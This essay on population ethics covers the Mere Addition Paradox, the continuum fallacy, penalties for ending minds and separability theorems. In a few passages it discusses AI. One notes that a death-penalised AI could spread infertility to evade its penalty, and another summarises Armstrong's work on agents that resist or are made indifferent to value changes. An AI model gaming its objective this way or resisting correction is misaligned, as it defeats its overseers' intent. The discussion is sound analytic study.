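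### Indecision and dependence on the menu

Path Independence already allows for some populations being neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, so admitting this does not avoid the argument. A path-independent agent chooses as if it had several complete, transitive rankings and permitted any option that comes top in at least one of them.

Suppose an agent can't decide between total and average utilitarianism. The total view ranks E first, then A+, then A. The average view ranks A first, then E, then A+. The agent permits A and E when all three are available, and satisfies both ethical premises. But it also permits E in a choice between A and E, as the theorem requires.

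One might doubt that this is repugnant, since the agent says only that it may choose E, not that E is better than A. Stewart quotes philosophers who find this weaker claim almost as repugnant as the original. The undecided agent could fairly reply that being undecided between A and E just means permitting both. But someone who is sure that A is better than E can't give this reply.

Path Independence also allows some judgements that depend on the menu. In a case that Stewart takes from Parfit, a couple may have no child or a child with a mild disability, and either choice is permissible. If they could also have the same child without the disability, having the child with the disability would be wrong, but having no child would still be permissible. These judgements satisfy Path Independence because they correspond to two rankings. Both put the child without the disability above the child with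 it, but one puts having no child first and the other puts it last. Boonin-Vail's solution needs a different kind of menu-dependence, which Path Independence excludes.

An additive value function gives every population a single score, so it always satisfies Path Independence. By the theorem, it must therefore accept the Repugnant Conclusion, violate Mere Addition, or violate Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. Total utilitarianism accepts the Repugnant Conclusion. An additive function with a critical level of 20 violates Mere Addition, because adding people at welfare level 1 makes things worse. One that counts only welfare above 20, and gives lives between 0 and 20 no value, violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, because A and A+ both score 800 while E scores 0, which ranks the unequal A+ above E. This last function resembles the perfectionist view that Stewart describes, on which the best things in life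 matter more than equality and total welfare.

### An objection to Path Independence

In the last part of his paper, Stewart considers a proposal by the philosopher Johann Frick. Frick holds that when A and A+ are the only options, both are permissible, because refusing A+ on grounds of equality would mean that many people with worthwhile lives never exist. But when E is also available, choosing A+ is unjust, because the people at the bottom could have had an equal share. E is too drab to choose, so only A is permissible.

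This satisfies Property α but violates Aizerman's Axiom, since removing the impermissible E makes A+ permissible. Frick's explanation has some appeal, because whether an agent treated people unjustly does seem to depend partly on what it could have done for them, even if it had good reason not to do it.

Stewart has two worries about turning this into a general theory. First, if the ranking may change with the menu in any way, the theory excludes nothing, because we could explain any set of choices by saying that the chosen options on each menu rank above the others. The second worry arises if we instead treat A+ in the presence of E as a different option from A+ on its own. Conditions like Property α apply only when the same option appears on two menus, so they never apply if every change of menu creates new options.

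Frick's view also gives a different verdict when the agent knows it will get all three options one after another. He holds that the agent should then treat them as if they were available together. This means it should refuse A+ even while A is the only alternative on offer. Foresight therefore restores Path Independence, but the view then violates Mere Addition. The objection applies only if the agent doesn't know what it will face next.

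Stewart then considers replacing Aizerman's Axiom with Weak γ. Under Weak γ, if an option is the only permissible one on one menu and is permissible on another, it is permissible when the two menus are combined. Frick's choices satisfy both Weak γ and Property α. But the rankings behind those choices need no longer be transitive, which many population ethicists would find harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion.

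Cato (2024), in *Acyclic population ethics and menu-dependent relations*, constructs a rule that produces Frick's choices from one fixed relation. On this rule, X is better than Y in either of two cases:

- X and Y have the same size, and X has the higher total.
- X is smaller and has the higher average, and Y is not simply X with extra people.

An option is permissible if nothing else on the menu is better. Neither A nor A+ is better than the other, E is better than A+, and A is better than E, so only A is permissible when all three are available. Strict improvements cannot form a cycle. No population is better than a smaller one, so all the populations in a cycle would have to be the same size. The total would then have to rise at every step, which is impossible if the last step returns to the starting population.

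But an agent can still cycle if it takes steps that are merely permissible. It may move from A to A+ for free, then pay a little to move to E and a little more to return to A. This is a money pump, although the agent could have refused the first move.

Under the rule, it is also better to add one miserable person to A than ten people with worthwhile lives. Adding one person at −1 gives an average of about 91, while adding ten people at 10 gives an average of 55. Cato notes that comparing the worst-off people instead of the averages avoids this result. Even then, adding the ten worthwhile lives isn't better than adding the miserable one, because the rule never ranks a larger population above a smaller one.

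Cato also shows that the paradox still arises if Path Independence is weakened to transitivity of strict preferences between pairs. Under this weaker condition, if only A is permissible against E, and only E against A+, then only A is permissible against A+. So rejecting Path Independence because it demands too much consistency across very large menus wouldn't remove the paradox.

Circles can also arise when values don't change with the menu. *Sources of transitivity* (2022) argues that "better than" can fail to be transitive if fixed values have several dimensions that combine in a non-additive way. For example, suppose an observer compares populations by a majority of three criteria: total welfare, average welfare, and the welfare of the ten best-off people, with population size breaking ties. The third criterion ranks A+ first, then A, then E. A+ beats A on total welfare and the third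 criterion. E beats A+ on total and average welfare. A beats E on average welfare and the third criterion. The majority verdicts form a circle, even though each criterion gives the same ranking whatever is on the menu.

### Judging the steps or judging the end

*Integral versus differential ethics*, by Stuart Armstrong, describes two ways of responding to the paradox. Differential reasoning judges the steps first, so if adding happy people and sharing welfare more equally both seem right, the resulting population must be right too. Integral reasoning first compares that huge, drab population with A, and if it is clearly worse, at least one of the steps must be wrong.

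Armstrong leans towards integral reasoning and suspects that philosophers overuse the differential kind because small, simple claims are easier to analyse. In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, he admits that integral reasoning can stop the sequence at a fairly arbitrary point, because it rejects a step only for where that step leads. Someone who chooses a critical level of 20 to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion may have no independent reason for preferring 20 to 19.

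One commenter hoped that the two methods would agree if people used them perfectly. If the Repugnant Conclusion is false, a perfect differential reasoner would spot the bad step without looking ahead. If it is true, a perfect integral reasoner would see this without going through the steps. The commenter conceded that this might just be optimism. Someone replied that ethics involves choosing between conflicting values, so there is no reason to expect the methods to agree.

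For anyone who ranks populations by a single score, direct and step-by-step comparisons agree, because the changes in score along a route add up to the difference between its ends. This is true both on the total view and with a critical level of 20, but supporters of the two views could know all the same facts about the populations and still disagree about which score to use, and so about whether the first step is an improvement.

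Other commenters suggested that people misjudge each step slightly and that the errors accumulate. One recommended taking smaller steps until the total is right. Another answered that this fails if the errors shrink only in proportion to the steps, since ten times as many steps with a tenth of the error each give the same total error. But the argument doesn't need many small steps. As a further comment pointed out, a single step can add any number of barely happy people. Stewart's example goes from A to E in two moves, so any mistake must be in one of two quite simple judgements.

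### The Continuum Fallacy

Parfit later gave a longer argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the Continuum Argument, in which everyone within each population is equally well off. Its premise is that for any population of people with worthwhile lives, some much larger population of people who are slightly worse off would be better. If we start with A and apply this premise repeatedly, people are slightly worse off at each step. Parfit concluded that the series eventually reaches lives barely worth living.

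Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, points out that this doesn't follow, because a quantity can keep falling forever without reaching a given lower level. If welfare starts at 100 and falls by 20, then 10, then 5, halving each time, the total reduction is always less than 40, so welfare never reaches 60.

A concrete score shows how every step can be an improvement without leading to the Repugnant Conclusion. Let n people with a welfare of w each have a score of

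V = w × n / (n + 10)

| People | Welfare of each | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 53.3 |
| 40 | 70 | 56 |
| 80 | 65 | 57.8 |
| 160 | 62.5 | 58.8 |

If the table continued, the score would keep rising and welfare would keep falling, but neither would ever reach 60. Parfit's premise is true under this scoring rule, because enough extra people can always make up for a small enough drop in welfare. But the Repugnant Conclusion is false under it, because n / (n + 10) is always less than 1, so no number of people with a welfare of 50 or below can match A's score of 50.

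The limit of 50 depends on the population we started with. If A had contained only one person at 100, the limit would be about 9.

This score ranks every pair of populations precisely. Parfit and several later philosophers thought that escaping the argument required imprecise comparisons. For example, Hájek and Rabinowicz argue that some populations in the series are only "almost better" than the ones before them. Broome replies that we could presumably improve such a population until it was better. Only a limit like the one above could prevent this throughout the series, and that limit blocks the Repugnant Conclusion whether or not any comparisons are imprecise.

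The argument becomes valid if we adopt the stronger premise that enough extra people can always make up for a loss of one unit of welfare per person. Welfare can then fall from 100 to 1 in 99 steps, and the Repugnant Conclusion follows. This premise is false on the score above. Extra people can't always make up for drops of 20 either. Enough of them can make up for a fall from 100 to 80, and then from 80 to 60, but no number can make up for a fall from 60 to 40.

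Broome thinks people find the stronger premise attractive because they confuse two similar claims. One is that for every population, extra people can make up for a drop if it is small enough. The other is that the same size of drop can be made up for in every population. He compares this to Zeno's argument that an arrow never reaches its target. Wherever the arrow is, it has some small distance left to travel, but no one small distance is always left. He seems right that intuition is a poor guide to this distinction. Still, someone might consider both claims and sincerely accept the stronger one, and Broome gives them no reason to abandon it except that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

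Chang notes in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit's argument doesn't involve a continuum in the strict mathematical sense. If welfare came in smallest units, a series that kept falling would have to reach the bottom, and the Continuum Argument would be valid. Broome answers that Parfit's premise might then be false, but only for populations far larger than any we could have, so our practical conclusions would stay the same.

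The fallacy also undermines an argument by the philosopher Larry Temkin that "better than" is not transitive. He imagined a series of ever milder pains, starting with torture, and assumed that it would eventually reach the discomfort of a hangnail. Dale Dorsey made the same assumption about a series running from the loss of a life to a headache.

But the fallacy doesn't affect the Mere Addition Paradox. In the repeated rounds above, welfare falls by two-fifths each time, so it eventually drops below any positive level. Stewart's version takes only two steps, and the score in the table can avoid the paradox only by violating a premise. If we extend the score to unequal populations by using average welfare for w, the original A+, with 10 people at 100 and 10 at 10, scores 36.7. This is less than A's 50, so the score violates Mere Addition.

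An additive score allows fewer choices of where to put the limit. If a life at some level of welfare adds any fixed positive amount, enough such lives will outweigh any finite population. A limit like the one above therefore can't be higher than the level at which lives start to add value.

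## Scoring whole histories instead of populations

The observer chooses between histories that start from an existing population, rather than between populations alone. In P, it can leave the forest-lovers alone or kill them and create Q. In Q, it can leave the city-lovers alone or kill them and create P. A single score on these four histories can rank leaving the residents alone higher in both cases, even though no score on populations can put P above Q and also Q above P.

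Once the score applies to histories, "Q from the start" and "Q after the agent destroyed P" can have different values, even though both end with the same 100 city-lovers in the same cities. The loop test is no longer a problem either, because an agent that replaces P with Q and then Q with P now has 200 killings in its history and so hasn't returned to where it began.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem guarantees

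The standard reason for expecting such a score to exist is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It starts with a set of options and an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with those options as prizes. The preferences must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: liking one lottery at least as much as another is transitive.
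- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

There is then a utility function on the options such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The theorem doesn't specify what the options are. The usual examples are things like fruit, but niplav (2023) remarks that defenders of the theory switch to whole histories of the universe when pressed. The observer needs the options to be whole histories too.

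The observer's original rule covers what to do in P and what to do in Q, but it doesn't rank leaving P alone against creating Q on an empty planet. Nobody ever faces that choice, because a planet can't be both inhabited and empty. But the theorem requires completeness, so it applies only if the observer also ranks these histories and every gamble between them. Even then, niplav notes, there is no guarantee that anyone could compute the resulting function.

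The theorem doesn't require the score to be additive, because its independence condition is about gambles. An agent can satisfy that condition while caring about average welfare or anything else.

### A penalty for ending minds

A simple score for a history is the total welfare of the minds alive at its end, minus a penalty k for each mind the agent ended during it.

| History | Score | With k = 1 | With k = 3 |
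|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves P alone | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The agent replaces P with Q | 1,200 − 100k | 1,100 | 900 |
| The agent leaves Q alone | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The agent replaces Q with P | 1,000 − 100k | 900 | 700 |
| The agent creates P on an empty planet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The agent creates Q on an empty planet | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

An agent in P leaves the forest-lovers alone if k is above 2, and an agent in Q leaves the city-lovers alone for any nonnegative k. On an empty planet there is nobody to kill, so the agent creates Q. The residents' rule couldn't produce all three of these results.

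The agent's standard also stays the same throughout. Suppose it destroys P by mistake. The 100 deaths then lower the score of every remaining option equally, so they don't affect its next choice, and it goes on to protect the city-lovers. It has no reason to rewrite itself beforehand, because it will make its later choices by the same score it uses today. This removes the time inconsistency that troubled Dai.

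The penalty reproduces the observer's choices but not the strength of its preferences. Under the existing-minds rule, going from P to Q loses 800 points. To match this, 1,200 − 100k must be 800 less than 1,000, so k must be 10. Going from Q to P loses 1,100 points, which requires k to be 9, so no single constant matches both losses.

We could subtract 10 for each forest-lover killed and 9 for each city-lover, but this works only if there are just two worlds. The 10 is the difference between a city-lover's welfare of 12 in Q and the 2 that a forest-lover gives Q. If the newcomers had a welfare of 15, and the forest-lovers still gave the newcomers' world a 2, the penalty for each of the same deaths would have to be 13. The penalty for killing a forest-lover would then depend on how happy its replacement is, so the score would no longer be additive.

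With a constant k, it is additive:

V(h) = Σ (wᵢ − k eᵢ)

Here h is a history, and wᵢ is mind i's welfare from the time of the choice onwards, which is zero if the agent kills that mind at once. eᵢ is 1 if the agent ends mind i and 0 otherwise. The sum includes the dead as well as the living. Each term depends only on one mind's life, provided a life includes how it ends.

The penalty for ending a life can vary with the life and still be additive. For example, it could be larger for a mind with many unfinished plans. But suppose there are 100 forest-lovers, and killing the last one carries an extra penalty of 500 because a whole way of life disappears. The penalty for killing any one of them then depends on whether any of the other 99 are still alive, so it isn't additive.

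### How large a penalty, and for which deaths

Enough newcomers will outweigh any fixed penalty. If k is 10, the agent kills the forest-lovers only if it can replace them with at least 167 city-lovers. One participant in an online discussion of total utilitarianism thought that creating a vast number of happy people might justify killing one slightly less happy person, but that creating just one would not. If it takes a million city-lovers to justify killing one forest-lover, k must be about 12 million.

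Some people would say that no number is large enough. This view conflicts with continuity. Suppose the agent prefers creating Q on a second, empty planet to doing nothing, and prefers doing nothing to killing one forest-lover. If avoiding killing takes absolute priority over welfare, no gamble between creating Q and killing is exactly as good as doing nothing, because the gamble is worse than doing nothing if it carries any chance of killing and better if it carries none. Such an agent has no utility function of the kind the theorem provides. It would also find it hard to act at all, since most actions carry a tiny risk of killing somebody.

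If the penalty covered every death, and every mind eventually died, each life would contribute w − k, which is critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of k. With a k of 10, creating the forest-lovers would be worth nothing, even though they have good lives. To avoid this, the penalty should apply only to deaths that the agent causes.

But the agent can then look for ways around it. Another participant in the discussion suggested adding deaths to the utility function with a suitable multiplier, but noted that an AI might instead spread infertility and wait a few generations. In P, the agent could sterilise the forest-lovers, let them die of old age and then build Q without any penalty. This may be acceptable if the aim was to protect existing minds, apart from the misery of those who wanted children. Keeping a forest-loving population going would require something like the extra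 500 for the last forest-lover.

The agent could change the forest-lovers' tastes instead of killing them, so the score needs another penalty of more than 2 for each mind the agent alters. That penalty can be additive too. But no fixed penalty is large enough if there is no limit to how satisfied the agent can make a mind by altering it.

### Why minds might not be replaceable

Nebel (2021) observes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that classical utilitarians believe we can have a duty to end a worthwhile life to create another. Many people reject this and think there is strong reason to preserve valuable lives, artworks and friendships even when something equally good or better could replace them.

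The philosopher G. A. Cohen made this a general principle in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), which defends a bias in favour of keeping what has value, even when one could replace it with something more valuable. A review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes the bias as not absolute, so a large enough gain can outweigh it, just as it can outweigh a finite k. Cohen argues that someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one cares only about the beauty the old statue contains, not about the statue itself.

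Nebel agrees that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but doubts that this rules out replacement. If you value a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it in acquiring another of hers that is just as valuable, you can value both dresses for their own sake without having much to regret. Cohen's principle also seems to apply too broadly. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody has a reason to prolong it when a slightly better one is available.

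Samuel Scheffler proposes instead that we have reason to preserve valuable things if we value them. People don't value individual sensations in this way, so his proposal avoids the problem about sensations. But it would give an agent that had never cared about the forest-lovers no conservative reason to spare them.

Nebel prefers a principle limited to valuable beings for whom things can go well or badly, and bases it on our reasons to care about their good. This principle best fits a penalty on ending minds, because a forest-lover, unlike a sensation, has a good of its own. The reason to spare the forest-lover also doesn't depend on whether the agent is fond of it.

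Other philosophers think ordinary views about value can explain much of what moved Cohen. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that a consequentialist can count historical significance as a source of value, so that an old thing is worth more than a perfect copy. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of severing our attachments. That pain is already part of welfare, so it needs no separate penalty. But it gives little reason against replacing everyone at once, because nobody is left to grieve. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that Cohen's own cases don't favour his principle over standard views, although a different case does for people who share his attitude.

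### Is it just status quo bias?

The observer protects P when P exists and Q when Q exists. This may look to a psychologist like status quo bias, the tendency to prefer something because it is the current state of affairs. In experiments, people choose an option more often when the experimenter labels it the status quo, even when the choice is the colour of a new car.

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, discusses a test that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed for irrational preferences for the status quo. The test is to ask people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would also oppose a change in the opposite direction. Most people who oppose raising human intelligence would also oppose lowering it. They need to explain why the present level is best, and if they can't, we should suspect bias.

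Conservatism partly explains path-dependent preferences, because a change in either direction might destroy something valuable. Nebel draws a comparison with the biblical story of Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. However good the new children are, Job has reason to regret losing the first ones. Likewise, the observer can object to killing the people in P without claiming that P is the best possible world.

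Nebel also imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with no cost, confusion or accidents. Many people would say that the status quo is no reason to refuse. The penalty likewise doesn't favor something just because it already exists. If the planet had forests but no minds, an agent using the penalty would cut them down and build Q, whereas an agent attached to whatever exists might keep them.

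So a positive k doesn't have to come from bias, though bias could still make people choose too large a k. Nebel warns that people may use conservatism to rationalise keeping the status quo too often. His defence also doesn't support making the penalty constant for each mind, so additivity needs some other argument. He thinks an outcome is better when people act on their reasons to preserve what is valuable, but he denies that this improvement grows in proportion to the number of things preserved.

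### Compensating for a change of evaluator

Another way to score histories keeps the existing-minds rule and adjusts the score when the population changes. It comes from work on AI systems that learn their values. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it may first ask which is right. If it judges its future actions by its present values, each cake or death counts for half a point. Without asking, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up with one cake or three deaths, which averages only 1, so it doesn't ask.

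This is the same problem that gave the agent in P a reason to freeze the forest-lovers' preferences. Armstrong proposes an agent that maximizes one utility function before the change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. A balancing term can do this by making up the difference between the utility the agent expects with the change and without it.

Suppose again that the forest-lovers will die of old age and city-lovers will replace them. If the agent freezes its preferences, it keeps the forests and expects a score of 1,000. If it doesn't, it will later build cities and score 1,200 by the city-lovers' preferences. Adding a balancing term of −200 to the second score makes the two futures equal, so the agent has no reason to freeze. Once the city-lovers exist, the −200 applies to all the agent's options, and it builds the cities they want.

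But the balancing term also removes reasons to prevent a change. If it applied to killings, the agent would be indifferent between leaving the forest-lovers alone and replacing them, since both would come to 1,000. Armstrong restricts the method to changes that the programmers want the agent to accept, and says the agent shouldn't go along with illegitimate ones. For P, this might mean a balancing term for natural deaths and a penalty for killings.

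Participants in an online discussion considered whether indifference could rescue views on which only existing people count. On such a view, someone may be indifferent today between creating a happy person and creating a sad one. But if one of the two is created overnight, the same agent will care a great deal tomorrow whether that person is happy or sad. One critic accepted that a utility function over histories could represent the agent's preferences on both days, but doubted that this would help much. The agent might still make bets or changes to its own abilities that it would later regret. The critic thought a more reflective agent might try to strike a bargain among all the selves it expected to become.

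The critic's doubt seems justified. Suppose somebody offers the agent one point today to give the newcomer a welfare of −10 instead of 10. The newcomer's expected welfare cancels against the balancing term, so the agent accepts. Tomorrow it would give up as many as 20 points to undo the deal. An agent using the penalty would refuse the offer, because it counts the newcomer's welfare from the start. But for the same reason, it thinks that creating happy people makes the world better, which people who hold these views wanted to deny.

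### When finer descriptions excuse anything

Scoring histories may seem to make consistency too easy. Armstrong notes that one can model any decision-making agent as maximizing some utility function, perhaps a very complicated one. Von Weizsäcker's piano owner, whose trades left him €200 poorer, can make himself perfectly consistent by saying that he most values the history in which he makes exactly those trades.

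Broome raised a version of this objection in *Weighing Goods* (1991), and Mamou reconstructs it in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018). Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem circular. But Maurice says that staying home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, and isn't when he could have gone to Rome. If staying home is a different outcome in each case, his preferences aren't circular.

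Broome points out that if anyone may split outcomes like this, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of choice. He therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could let people split outcomes however they like, but require them to be indifferent between them when nothing justifies a preference.

Some splits clearly pass this test. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but chooses the small apple over the big one to leave the big one for the host. Taking the big apple is rude only when the alternative is the small one, and politeness is a good reason to distinguish the two cases.

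Broome's answer requires a rule about which differences are worth caring about, which many decision theorists can't accept because they hold that any consistent preferences are rational. The philosopher James Dreier offers them a milder test, which is to ask Maurice how he would rank staying home when he could have gone to Rome against mountaineering. If he prefers staying home, he does care about what the alternative was. Mamou objects that someone could fail this test and still have sensible preferences. For example, a person might choose home over Rome because turning down home for Rome would make them homesick, and still prefer mountaineering to home. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes the description of the options for granted and that we need a separate theory to determine which descriptions are legitimate.

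The observer can at least answer Dreier's kind of question. With a k of 3, Q on an empty planet is better than leaving P alone, which is better than Q after the killings. The observer treats the two routes to Q differently because one involves 100 deaths. Broome's principle allows this if killing somebody is worse than never creating them, as Nebel's arguments suggest. It wouldn't allow the observer to prefer one route to another because of an irrelevant difference, such as the day on which Q was built.

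It also does not seem to allow an exact match with the existing-minds scores. Matching them required raising the penalty for killing the same forest-lover from 10 to 13 when its replacement was happier, and it is hard to see why a killing should be worse because the replacement will enjoy life more.

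## What adding up across minds requires

A history's score stays additive if each killing carries a fixed penalty, but not if killing the last forest-lover carries an extra one. Likewise, a value function on populations can take account of what each mind values and remain additive, but only if no mind's contribution depends on what other minds value.

### Caring about each mind, or about how minds differ

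Suppose an observer admires the love of cities and multiplies every city-lover's welfare by 1.1. Q then scores 1,320 instead of 1,200, and P still scores 1,000. Here f depends on a mind's tastes as well as its welfare, whereas the formula Σ f(wᵢ) treats minds with the same welfare alike. But each city-lover in Q contributes 13.2 regardless of who else exists, so the score is still a sum of fixed numbers. Additivity therefore allows this favouritism, though it may be objectionable.

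Suppose instead that the observer likes variety and scores a population by its total welfare plus 3 for each distinct kind of mind. The observer can create either a forest-lover with a welfare of 10.5 or a city-lover with a welfare of 10.

| | With the forest-lover | With the city-lover |
|---|---|---|
| On an empty planet | 10.5 + 3 = 13.5 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| In P | 1,010.5 + 3 = 1,013.5 | 1,010 + 6 = 1,016 |

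The forest-lover is the better choice on an empty planet, and the city-lover is the better choice in P. No additive function gives both results, because it would always assign the forest-lover the same value, a, and the city-lover the same value, b. The forest-lover is better on the empty planet only if a is greater than b. In P, the 100 residents add the same amount to both totals, so the city-lover is better only if b is greater than a.

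Additivity requires each mind's number to stay the same when the other minds change. Dividing each bonus among the minds of that kind does not meet this requirement. Each forest-lover in P would contribute 10.03, but a forest-lover with the same welfare would contribute 13 if it were alone. The contributions in P add up to its score of 1,003. However, we can divide any score among the minds in a world after the fact, so a matching total does not show that the score is additive.

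An additive function can still favour variety when variety makes minds better off. If each forest-lover in P gained 0.03 from having a city-lover around, adding a city-lover would raise the residents' total by 3, and total utilitarianism would favour adding the city-lover too. But the addition would then affect the residents, whereas the observer who likes variety prefers the city-lover even if no forest-lover ever learns that it exists.

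### From separability to a sum

Under some further assumptions, a separable ranking must be additive. Blackorby and Donaldson (1984), in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*, derived a family of rankings that they called critical-level generalized utilitarianism:

V(X) = Σ [g(wᵢ) − g(c)]

Here g is an increasing function and c is the critical level. If g(w) = w, this is ordinary critical-level utilitarianism. If g rises more and more slowly, a given gain in welfare counts for more when it goes to someone worse off, a view known as prioritarianism.

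According to Tarsney and colleagues, full separability leads to this family if the ranking also meets four conditions:

- Anonymity: it doesn't matter which individual has which welfare level.
- Completeness: any two populations are comparable.
- Pareto: if the same minds exist in two outcomes, and some fare better in one while none fare worse, that outcome is better.
- Continuity: a small enough change in welfare doesn't reverse a strict ranking.

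Leximin is separable but fails continuity, which is why it isn't additive in the usual sense.

We can work out g from trades between minds. Suppose that raising one mind's welfare from 1 to 3 exactly makes up for another's falling from 1 to 0. Separability implies that this trade stays fair whatever everyone else's welfare is, so we can treat the two changes as equal in value. If g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1, then g(3) must be 2. Other trades determine the rest of g. If an observer dislikes inequality, the terms of a fair trade may depend on the welfare of the other minds, and then no single g fits all the trades.

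Sakamoto (2022) shows in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that separability also makes the critical level the same for every population. Suppose that adding a mind at level c to some population X makes the world neither better nor worse. By separability, we can add any other population Y to both sides, so X + Y is exactly as good as X + Y with the extra mind. We can then remove X from both sides, so Y is exactly as good as Y with the extra mind, and c is the critical level for Y too. Average utilitarianism doesn't meet this requirement, because its critical level is 10 in P and 12 in Q.

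*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) derives the same family from a condition that looks weaker, called independence of the utilities of the dead. Roughly, it means that we can ignore people whose lives are already over when we compare two futures. If a ranking depends only on how well whole lives go and not on when they take place, this condition is close to full separability, because we can treat any unaffected person as someone who lived long ago. The paper also shows that such a framework rules out discounting the welfare of future people.

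These results are about welfare alone, so they exclude the observer who gives city-lovers extra weight. A later handbook chapter, *Utilitarianism and the theory of justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2002), takes a theorem about when a ranking can depend only on welfare, extends it to populations of different sizes, and then characterizes the same additive family.

### Additivity from choices under risk

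It is also possible to derive additivity without assuming separability. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, start with lotteries over outcomes. Each lottery gives every individual a prospect, which is that individual's own set of chances of faring well or badly. The paper makes three main assumptions:

- Anteriority: two lotteries are equally good if every individual has the same prospect in both.
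- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone has the same prospect and is certain to end up equally well off, the lottery is as good as that prospect is for one person.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a lottery has several branches, swapping the people within one branch makes no difference.

With a fixed population, only one way of ranking lotteries satisfies all three conditions. It treats each lottery as the prospect of having an equal chance of being anyone in the population, and ranks the lotteries by comparing those prospects. To allow for different populations, the paper includes possible people and treats non-existence as a possible outcome in a prospect. This requires one more condition, that adding the same chance of non-existence to two prospects never changes which is better. Otherwise the ranking could depend on how many people we include who certainly won't exist.

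These assumptions still allow rankings that are not separable. In one of the paper's examples, four people have the welfare levels below, and each unit of welfare is weighted by the square of the fraction of people who reach it.

| Welfare of the four people | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | 0.81 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.31 |

In both halves of the table, the first two people get either 1 each or 5 and 0. Equality between them is better if the other two people have 1, but inequality is better if the other two have 0. An egalitarian might defend this by saying that the inequality in the second row spoils a perfectly equal society, whereas the third row is already quite unequal.

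To get a sum, McCarthy and colleagues add the independence condition from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, applied to each individual's prospects. The best lottery is then the one with the highest expected total utility. They also show that, given their other assumptions, this condition is essentially equivalent to a form of separability and to a form of the Pareto principle. Someone who accepts the assumptions but rejects separability must therefore reject the matching Pareto principle, under which we judge lotteries by how good each person's prospect is for that person. A strong enough Pareto principle and Two-Stage Anonymity are sufficient by themselves.

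*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming expected utility theory for either society or individuals. It shows that two weak dominance conditions, one over possible states of the world and one over individuals, lead to a function that is additive across both.

The observer who likes variety should reject Anteriority. Suppose Ann and Ben will each have a welfare of 10, and each has an even chance of loving forests or cities. If a single coin toss gives them both the same taste, the observer's score will be 23. If the toss instead determines which of them loves forests and which loves cities, the score will be 26. Ann and Ben each have the same prospects in both lotteries, so Anteriority implies that the lotteries are equally good. It also rules out the egalitarian view that tossing a coin to give both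 of them 10 or both of them 0 is better than tossing it to decide which one gets 10. Both conflicts arise because the observer and the egalitarian care about how people's outcomes go together, while Anteriority depends only on each person's separate chances.

By contrast, the framework may allow extra weight for city-lovers, because its description of how someone fares can include their tastes as well as their circumstances.

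If we drop continuity, the theorem also allows a broader kind of sum, in which each life's value can be a list of numbers. For example, an excellent life could be worth (1, 0) and a barely good life (0, 1). We then compare worlds by the total of the first entries, breaking ties by the total of the second. A million barely good lives come to (0, 1,000,000), which is below (1, 0). This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion while still adding up across minds. The drawback is that even a tiny chance of one excellent life is better than the certainty of any number of barely good lives. Leximin also becomes additive in this broader sense.

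### What giving up separability buys

Rejecting separability would be more attractive if it solved other problems. Total utilitarianism implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Average utilitarianism avoids it but, like Cato's rule, implies the Sadistic Conclusion that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than people whose lives are.

Sakamoto shows that a ranking can avoid both conclusions and still satisfy anonymity, Pareto, continuity and a mild preference for equality. The ranking scores each population by adding two numbers. The first rises with total welfare but stays below a fixed ceiling, such as 1. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare, or zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less. Ten people with a welfare of 100 therefore score more than 100, while a population with a welfare of 1 scores less than 2, however large it is.

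Under the resulting ranking, adding one mind can greatly lower a population's score. P scores more than 10, but adding one forest-lover with a welfare of 0 brings its score below 1. Even if every other resident's welfare rose to a million, P would still rank below a world containing only one mind with a welfare of 1. Sakamoto makes the same point with a galactic utopia of trillions of happy people, and considers the result implausible. Another ranking in the paper drops continuity instead, but then one slightly bad life outweighs any amount of happiness.

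A stronger requirement is that adding a better group to any population is always better than adding a worse one. Sakamoto treats failures of this requirement as a weak form of the Sadistic Conclusion and proves that avoiding them all is equivalent to separability. This may be a weaker defence of separability than it sounds, because "sadistic" seems the wrong word for some of the failures. The observer who likes variety ranks the forest-lover above the city-lover on an empty planet but prefers to add the city-lover to P. Both have good lives, and a defender of variety would say that the life that is better on its own needn't be the better addition.

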